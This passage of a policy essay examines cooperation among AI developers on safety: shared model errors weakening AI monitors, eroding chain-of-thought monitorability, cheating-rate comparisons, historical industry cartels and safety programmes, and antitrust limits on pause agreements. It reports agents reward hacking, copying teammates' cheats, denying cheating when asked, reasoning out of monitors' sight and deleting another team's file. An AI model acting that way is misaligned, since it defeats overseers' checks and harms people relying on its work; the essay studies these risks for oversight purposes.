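where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability a model gives each answer, instead of only its final choice.

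By this measure too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Training models to follow instructions strengthened the trend, which suggests common training methods are part of the cause. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This is a serious problem when one AI checks another, because the judge is most lenient towards the models whose errors it is most likely to share.

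Other studies found the same pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample failed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer to a typical question. Across questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

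In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. But a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the weaker models outvoted the best one with the same wrong answer.

All four studies test knowledge or judgement, and models that get the same law wrong won't necessarily share dangerous habits. The evidence is still enough to reject the assumption that models from different companies provide independent checks. A developer that uses an AI monitor should measure how often the monitor and the monitored model fail on the same cases.

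AI agents can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

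In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A safety team that uses groups of agents therefore has a reason to keep some agents apart, and to remove bad work from the shared record instead of only marking it rejected.

Automation could also narrow the search. Anthropic used to rely partly on hundreds of outsiders, who earned rewards for finding ways past its safeguards. In October 2026 it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated red-teaming system and met its goal of matching or exceeding what those people found together. The system can run all the time and will probably find more faults. But hundreds of people bring different habits and hunches, so Anthropic would be wise to keep inviting them.

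### A shared bet on visible reasoning

Many developers rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, so they depend on the same property of their models. Reading a model's written reasoning takes little effort, but it reveals bad intentions only if the text reflects the thinking behind the model's actions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from rival companies and outside institutes, recommends more work on monitoring models' chains of thought. The paper calls this monitoring a new and fragile opportunity, warns that it will miss some misbehaviour, and recommends that developers use it alongside other methods. It also asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its arguments that its systems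 are safe. Arb lists 17 outputs on chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025.

Visible reasoning is becoming less informative. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight of AI might erode. By December, tests of new models had confirmed much of the concern. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

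*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports on a test in which models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that take about 40. A model that can reason this much without writing may leave the important part of its thinking out of the text. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

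OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) shows that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and every frontier developer tries to improve prediction. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can also give models more control over what their reasoning shows. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Developers that rely on visible reasoning will therefore lose some of its protection at about the same time, even if they differ in other ways.

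It was reasonable to depend on this method while it worked, but it would be a mistake to count it as a permanent layer of defence, or to count each company's version as a separate layer. OpenAI's result also gives some support to Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity, because slower progress in prediction should slow the loss of this method.

Whether developers were protecting visible reasoning was still disputed after the 2025 paper. In September 2026 some safety researchers argued that Astra was doing less of its reasoning in text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, warned against a race toward models that people cannot monitor. The 2025 paper had asked developers to test and report how well people could monitor their models, and the European Union's code of practice calls for such a report to its AI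 Office. Common reporting suits the problem well because keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce its performance, and reports would show each developer whether its rivals are accepting the same loss.

### Two interpretability teams change course

Interpretability could replace some of what monitors lose, because it examines a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons included the decline of visible reasoning and Anthropic's increasing need for these tools to investigate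 incidents involving its own models.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions the team can test on current models. A result from Anthropic influenced the team. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that, in work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex techniques.

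One company's published finding thus helped move a rival's research in a direction the company later took itself. Sharing should work this way if the finding reliably indicates which research will succeed. In simulations, however, researchers also abandon a good method together in this way after discouraging results. Interpretability was the second-largest topic in the companies' papers up to 2024, so the change affects a large part of the research portfolio.

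The older approach hasn't disappeared. Anthropic's team continues some basic research on how models think, and Arb lists 33 outputs on reverse-engineering in 2025. Universities are also well placed to continue this work because much of it doesn't need the largest models, as Delaney and colleagues point out. If dangerous capabilities are only a few years away, the two companies are probably right to favour tools they can use soon. Funders should respond by giving more to the long-term work rather than making the same shift.

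### What comparing results can show

Variety is more useful when people can see which approaches do better. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

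The table gives some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
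| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and these companies may well have better safety methods. But a model's age, size and training can evidently matter more than which company built it. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost 55 percentage points, while the gap between Neon and the best OpenAI model is about 7. Even the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two.

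In an earlier comparison in July, UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit cheating when asked. The three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and the two Claude models in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026). This reverses the result of Gray Swan's test, in which OpenAI's models did better, and gives another reason for caution. The two tests used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

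UK AISI thinks cheating depends largely on the techniques used in training, not only on how capable a model is. If so, other developers could learn what works from the differences in Gray Swan's results, but only if they knew how each model was trained. A developer could provide a much more informative comparison by training two versions of one model that differ in a single safety method, sending both to an outside tester, and publishing the method with the results.

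## What happened when rivals in other industries cooperated on safety or research?

Companies in other industries have shared technical details with their rivals, with mixed results. From 1955 American carmakers shared patents and technical data on pollution controls, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay those controls. German carmakers later misused their cooperation in a similar way. Nuclear operators and airlines have shared safety information for decades while their safety records improved, but it is hard to say how much sharing contributed.

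### American carmakers and smog

In the early 1950s researchers discovered that cars were a major cause of smog. The carmakers' trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, decided that its industry should work on the problem together instead of competing. Under an agreement signed in July 1955, members exchanged technical data and could use each other's pollution-control patents without paying royalties. A company that bought rights to an outsider's patent had to try to get the same terms for the other members. The federal government encouraged carmakers to cooperate on pollution controls, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

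In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970).

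The government's evidence appears in a confidential Justice Department memorandum, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The department's lawyers believed that, in addition to the written agreement, the companies had informally promised that none would publicise a solution by itself and that all would install new devices on the same date.

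Their clearest example was a simple valve for the crankcase, the housing around the lower part of the engine, where about a quarter of a car's pollution escaped. By the end of the 1950s, General Motors had found that this valve, already used to keep mud out of military engines, could also stop the fumes. The 1955 agreement did not cover crankcases, so General Motors could have sold cleaner cars than its rivals. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to crankcases.

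They fitted the valve to 1961 models in California but waited until the 1963 models to fit it in the rest of the country. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard had been willing to fit it to all their 1962 cars. A Cadillac engineer wrote in 1961 that nothing prevented his company from doing the same, but that life would be easier if it didn't. The companies agreed to fit the valve nationwide after a senator called for legislation.

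Exhaust controls followed a similar course. California law required them on new cars about a year after a state board approved two devices. In March 1964, when several independent manufacturers were close to approval, the carmakers announced that they would meet the standard with their 1967 models. A Ford document recommended preparing to meet it a year earlier while publicly keeping to 1967. In June the board approved four devices from outside the industry. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own systems to their 1966 models, a year earlier than they had announced.

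One company acting alone could have ended the delay. Chrysler had its own system, which relied mainly on adjusting the engine, and in 1964 it supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars that used it. Its rivals considered this a breach of the industry's agreement. A manager at the chemical company Du Pont had earlier asked a Chrysler engineer why Chrysler didn't simply offer the system to the public, and the engineer replied that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler severely. In July 1964 the same manager wrote that if California approved Chrysler's system, General Motors and Ford probably couldn't hold out until 1967.

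The written agreement also gave the companies less reason to hurry, because any company that invented a better device had to share it, and those that had fallen behind could use it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that plan research together do more of it when spillovers are large, because the research cuts their costs. But pollution controls raised carmakers' costs and gave drivers nothing they would pay extra for, so the companies had a shared interest in not finding anything a regulator could require.

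The memorandum is a prosecutor's account. The companies settled without admitting anything, and no court ruled on its claims. The companies argued that they would have made less progress separately. The department's own lawyers rejected the claim that the carmakers had boycotted outsiders' exhaust devices, because the carmakers' systems worked at least as well.

States, cities and private citizens later sued to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. A federal judge dismissed 34 of these suits in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973) because antitrust law protects competition, not clean air. He called the cooperative programme "less than spectacular", but the plaintiffs had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. The documents are good evidence that the companies agreed to hold back equipment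 they already had, often for a year or two, but much weaker evidence that sharing research slowed invention.

The 1969 settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. It prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay devices or restrict publicity about them. It also ended the patent agreement and stopped the companies from exchanging unpublished applied research. They could still share basic research on pollution, methods of testing devices, and the results of tests on advanced prototypes. But they could not make a joint statement to a regulator about whether they could meet a standard unless the regulator had asked for one. This restriction mattered because a regulator that hears only one account of what is possible cannot check it against another.

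Lawyers for the plaintiffs said in court that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy". Congress had also passed a law requiring cuts of at least 90% in two major pollutants by the 1975 models, so the decree was not the only reason.

The decree became looser over time. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let parts of it lapse, but *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1981) set that agreement aside because the department had not followed the required public procedure. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) then allowed lawful joint research and development for the decree's remaining five years, but kept the ban on agreements to delay.

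### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, also began with technical meetings. They discussed selective catalytic reduction, a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires either a larger tank, which takes up space in the car, or more frequent refills.

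From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies used these meetings to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021). They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and they shared estimates of how much their cars would use, so each company knew that its rivals would not offer much cleaner cars.

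In July 2021 the European Commission ruled that this broke European competition law, which prohibits agreements that limit technical development as well as those that fix prices. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, as La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reports. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* describes the decision as the Commission's first penalty for an anti-competitive agreement on technical development. The Commission reduced all the fines by 20%, partly because it had not penalized this kind of agreement before.

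Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the decision was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*. The Commission had no objection to other parts of the cooperation: agreeing on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, discussing the quality of the fluid, and developing software together to control the dose. These steps made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company could clean its exhaust.

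*Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (2021) estimated the harm. Alé-Chilet, Chen, Li and colleagues built a statistical model of the European car market from sales between 2007 and 2018, then used it to simulate what would have happened if the companies had chosen their tanks separately. They found that collusion benefited both the carmakers and their customers, who got cheaper or more convenient cars. But the extra pollution did more harm to everyone else, leaving a net loss in the low billions of euros. This estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to health damage and on what the companies are assumed to have done otherwise.

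The same study explains the companies' incentive to act together. A carmaker whose vehicles are much dirtier than everyone else's is an obvious target for a regulator. If several large companies make equally dirty vehicles, each is less likely to be singled out, and the regulator may conclude that nobody can do better.

### How consortia, patent pools and cartels affected research

The car cases show that companies can misuse cooperation, but not how cooperation usually affects research. Economists have measured that effect in other industries by comparing companies or technologies covered by a cooperative arrangement with similar ones that were not.

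Fourteen American chipmakers formed the research consortium Sematech in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. The US government contributed about $100 million a year. Members worked together on manufacturing methods but continued to compete on the chips themselves. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, considered two ways the consortium might have affected its members' research spending. It should have made them spend more if they had been doing too little research because rivals would benefit, and let them spend less if they had been repeating each other's work.

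Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of Sematech's members with that of other American chipmakers, before and after Sematech began. Members spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, a cut of roughly 9%. This supports the idea that they had been duplicating work. However, spending figures don't show whether members learned as much as before, and members' spending might have diverged from other companies' even without Sematech.

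AI companies that pooled their safety research might also spend less on it. That would be a gain only if they used the savings well, for example on more safety research rather than on making their models more capable. An agreement to pool research would therefore need to require a minimum contribution from each member. Valuable secrets are also hard to pool. Sematech's members were reluctant to reveal their best manufacturing methods to each other, so the consortium moved towards improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. The closest equivalent in AI would be shared testing tools, since every developer needs them and no developer sells them.

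Studies of patent pools have found less favourable results. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, as the carmakers did. Lampe and Moser's *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2010) examines the first American pool, which sewing machine companies ran from 1856 to 1877. Patenting fell while the pool existed and recovered after it ended. The speed of sewing machines, a more direct measure of progress, also improved more slowly during the pool.

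One industry could be unusual, so Lampe and Moser's *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2016) examined patent pools in 20 more. These pools formed in the 1930s, when the US government was enforcing antitrust law less strictly. The study compared narrow fields of technology that contained pooled patents with closely related fields that did not. After a pool formed, patenting in its fields fell by roughly 15% relative to the related fields. Patenting fell mainly where the pool combined rival technologies that did the same job. Companies apparently had less reason to improve on a competitor's invention when they could use it.

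AI companies rarely depend on patents to protect safety methods, but the finding about rival technologies may still apply. Sharing complementary methods should do little harm. But if two companies each have a monitor and agree to use the same one, neither has much reason to look for a third. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, though, because a company can keep inventing without filing for any.

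Hyo Kang's *How Does Price Competition Affect Innovation?* suggests the opposite. Kang collected more than 400 price-fixing cases that the US government prosecuted between 1975 and 2016 and compared the colluding companies with similar ones that did not collude. While a cartel lasted, its members patented more and moved into a wider range of technologies. After it broke up, both effects faded. Higher profits may have paid for more research, or companies that could no longer compete on price may have tried to win customers with better products.

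The results may differ because the groups stopped competing on different things. Kang's cartels fixed prices but left their members free to compete on technology, while the German carmakers limited the technology and still competed on price. Together the studies suggest that research suffers when companies agree to limit the technology they would otherwise try to improve. The evidence is limited because Kang could study only cartels that the government caught, which may differ from those it missed.

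An agreement on the pace of AI development might raise profits too, by reducing the pressure to spend on ever larger models. Kang's findings give some reason to expect more research, but not more safety research in particular, because the companies would put the extra money wherever they expected the best return.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but no warning reached the staff at Three Mile Island. The accident turned much of the public against nuclear power. Every company that ran a reactor had reason to fear that a bad accident at another company's plant could close its own.

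Within the year, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of faults and sends warnings to all plants. About every two years it also inspects each plant, using a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. It gives the plant a rating, which it keeps from the public but discusses with the heads of the other companies, so a poor rating is embarrassing. A poor rating also leads to higher premiums, because the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets them.

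*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this pressure worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its leadership, and the top executives soon left. Criticism from peers was much more effective once a regulator had shown it was willing to close a plant.

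American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. Around 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, and by the 2000s it did so less than once a year. Reactors' output also rose from under 60% of the maximum to about 90%. These improvements fit what INPO was trying to achieve.

These improvements don't prove that INPO worked, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. Tighter regulation after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience could also have contributed. Later, many plants passed to owners who sold electricity in competitive markets and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no sign that this change made plants less safe, and some signs that it made them safer. INPO probably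 deserves part of the credit, because its work closely matched what improved, but nobody has measured how much.

Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors from INPO and the regulator had both missed the damage.

### Airlines and reports of near-misses

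In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the system because NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before releasing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Airlines have since also pooled data from their flight recorders, so analysts can find dangerous patterns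 that no pilot has reported.

Airlines show that direct rivals can share evidence about accidents even while competing fiercely on fares and routes. They lose little competitive advantage by sharing it, because few passengers choose an airline for being slightly safer than another, and a crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether airlines learn from each other. It tracked American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to see whether accidents became less common after earlier accidents and near-misses. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also learned from near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from those that gave no clear sign of serious danger. This is better evidence that airlines learn from each other than a falling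 accident rate alone, which also reflects better engines, collision warnings and training.

The January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people, shows what can happen when nobody acts on safety data. Investigators found that existing records contained more than 15,000 cases in about three years of helicopters and commercial planes coming close to each other around the airport, yet nobody had closed the dangerous helicopter route.

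### Which of these cases does AI resemble?

The table compares the cases on features that might explain why some went better than others.

| Case | What companies shared or agreed | Could one company still do better? | Who watched | Could outsiders see failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American smog controls | Patents, data and installation dates | Only by breaking the agreement | State and federal officials, who saw little of the companies' plans | They saw the smog, but not the delay |
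| German diesel exhaust | Limits on cleaning | Only by breaking the agreement | Regulators, who tested cars but didn't attend the meetings | Hardly at all |
| Sematech | Manufacturing methods | Yes, in its own chips | The government, as a funder | Yes, in lost sales |
| Patent pools of the 1930s | Patents, often on rival technologies | Yes, but with less to gain | Few people, as enforcement was weak | No, since nobody sees an invention that never happens |
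| Nuclear operators | Faults, inspections and staff | Yes, and ratings rewarded it | Other operators, an insurer and a regulator | Yes, in shutdowns and accidents |
| Airlines | Incident reports and flight data | Yes | NASA, the regulator and accident investigators | Yes, in crashes |

In the safety programmes with the best records, companies shared evidence of failures, each company was free to be safer than the rest, and an outsider could intervene. With so few cases, we can't tell which of these mattered most. Outside scrutiny seems the most likely, because the carmakers' agreements depended on keeping regulators from learning what was already possible.

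The smog pact delayed a remedy for pollution, whereas a pacing agreement would delay the source of the danger. Opponents of a pacing agreement might still compare the two, since both involve rivals agreeing to hold something back, but breaking them would have different effects. If Chrysler had broken the smog pact, people would have breathed cleaner air sooner. An AI company that ignored a limit on capability would build a more powerful model before it knew how to monitor it. A pacing agreement would also delay products that customers want, so this difference doesn't settle whether the agreement would be worthwhile.

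A pacing agreement could still contain terms like the carmakers'. Developers might agree to introduce a costly safeguard only when all of them were ready, or treat a common safety standard as the most anyone should do. They might also jointly tell a regulator that a stricter standard was impossible. The 1969 decree suggests simple protections. Each company could remain free to exceed the standard and publicise its methods, and could be required to report separately on what it can do. Government approval would not be enough, since officials had also encouraged the carmakers to cooperate.

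The diesel case has a close parallel in the monitoring of AI models' written reasoning. Keeping that reasoning readable may reduce performance, much as a larger AdBlue tank took up space. If only one developer let its models become hard to monitor, people could compare them with its rivals' models and object, but if every developer did so, a regulator might believe that the loss of monitoring was unavoidable. Developers could reach that point through competition alone, but they would be more comfortable there if they had an understanding with each other.

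INPO is an attractive model for the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier developer. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by showing a neighbour how its plant worked. AI developers compete directly, and an engineer on loan from a rival would learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators avoid much of this problem, but they know the systems less well than people who build them. INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Evaluators at AI companies have no such authority to turn to, which is a strong reason to doubt that peer pressure alone would have the same effect.

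AI developers may also fear one another's accidents less than nuclear operators did. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents helped persuade rivals to discuss a slowdown, but after a smaller accident, customers might just switch to a competitor.

Aviation is a better guide to sharing incidents, because airlines compete and still report. Removing names from an airline report usually hides who was involved, because there are many airlines and thousands of crews. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, so rivals could often guess whose model had misbehaved from the details that make a report useful. An AI reporting system would therefore need to rely less on anonymity and more on legal protection for companies that report promptly. California's requirement to report serious incidents to the state could be a starting point, but it covers only events that companies recognise as serious.

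Airlines learned little from near-misses that didn't look dangerous, and many of the most informative AI incidents may not look dangerous either. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests did minor damage, but the same behaviour in a more capable agent could be disastrous. A reporting system for AI would need analysts who look for patterns in such incidents across companies, and someone with the authority to act on what they find.

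## What does antitrust law allow, and should safety agreements be exempt?

AI developers can probably share safety findings and test each other's released models without breaking US antitrust law. An agreement to slow development is much riskier, because a court might treat it as a cartel whatever its purpose. The companies and some lawyers want Congress or the antitrust agencies to protect cooperation on safety. Critics reply that the law already allows enough cooperation, and that rivals who ask permission to hold back their products deserve suspicion.

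### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement, so a company that slows down by itself does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals later do the same for their own reasons.

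Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their purpose, such as agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Courts don't ask whether a particular agreement of this kind did any good, because they assume such agreements almost never do.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits:

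- The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
- The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible.
- The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the case. An agreement to pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that if a court saw the agreement as a limit on output, it would condemn it without considering the reasons for the pause.

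That outcome isn't certain, because the Supreme Court has told judges to reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreement they know well, and no court has judged an AI pause. In 1984 the Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to American colleges' limits on televised football because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its teams. The Court still ruled against the colleges under that more flexible test.

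The penalties make companies cautious even when they expect to win. Successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses, and a court can make any one member of the conspiracy pay the whole amount. If an illegal agreement cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $360 million and the companies would owe $1.08 billion. A company that saw a 1% chance of paying all of it would count that risk as a $10.8 million cost and turn down a safety collaboration worth $5 million to it, even if the public would gain far more.

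### Why "safety" is a weak defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, so a court could not accept that competition was too dangerous for one profession.

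Companies can still defend an agreement by showing that it improves what customers get. A common safety test, for example, lets buyers compare models, which strengthens competition. But the main argument for a pacing agreement is that competition makes developers careless, and the Court rejected that argument in *Professional Engineers*.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. The second reason seems to me a weak legal distinction, because a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer, and they are most of the people who cross it.

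The scale of the harm is a better reason to treat safety agreements differently. A pause that begins when a test finds a dangerous capability is also tied much more closely to a specific danger than a ban on discussing fees is.

One case is more favorable to the companies. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and MIT for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students whom more than one of them had admitted. MIT argued that the agreement left more money for poor students. MIT lost at trial, but in 1993 an appeals court held that the trial judge had dismissed these social benefits too quickly, and the parties then settled.

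Congress later exempted some agreements on aid, provided that the universities admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued 17 universities, arguing that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so lost the exemption. Several of the universities have paid more than $280 million in total to settle, while denying wrongdoing. An exemption for AI companies would probably also lead to lawsuits over whether they had met its conditions.

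### Sharing, testing and setting standards

The table applies these rules to the forms of coordination open to AI developers. The entries are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these arrangements in AI.

| Form of coordination | Likely legal position | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | No agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply | Statements inviting rivals to hold back products |
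| Sharing incidents and test findings | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Details of prices, release dates or future products |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason; probably lawful for released models | Early access that reveals a rival's plans |
| Common standards | Rule of reason; probably lawful if open and voluntary | Excluding rivals, or promising not to exceed the standard |
| Pooled research | Rule of reason | Limits on each member's own research |
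| Agreement on pace | Possibly illegal per se | Binding commitments and penalties |
| A single merged project | Merger law, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition | Few remaining rivals |

Sharing information becomes risky under antitrust law when it would help companies compete less. A developer that tells its rivals how an agent escaped from a test environment helps them fix the same weakness, but telling them when it will release its next model lets them work less urgently until then. Some information does both. For example, a safety test of an unreleased model may reveal a dangerous flaw and also show how far ahead its developer is.

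Safety standards have a mixed legal history. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, tried to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. AI companies could abuse a standard in the same way, for example by requiring a test that only the largest developers can afford.

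An agreement that assigned each company a different safety method to study could also raise antitrust problems. If the companies promised not to work on each other's methods, a court might see them as dividing up a market. The legal risk would be lower if each company promised a minimum effort on its assigned method and remained free to work on the others.

### Agreements to pause

Alaga and Schuett propose four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on a type of model after one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk depends mainly on who commits to what.

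| Basis for the pause | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides for itself | Developers can ignore it |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Moderate to high | Developers can stop using the auditor |
| A contract among the developers | High; possibly illegal per se | Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement |
| A law | Very low, because developers are obeying a statute | Congress has to pass it |

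Using an auditor makes the arrangement easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts have also found conspiracies among competitors who each signed a separate contract with the same go-between, knowing that the plan depended on the others joining.

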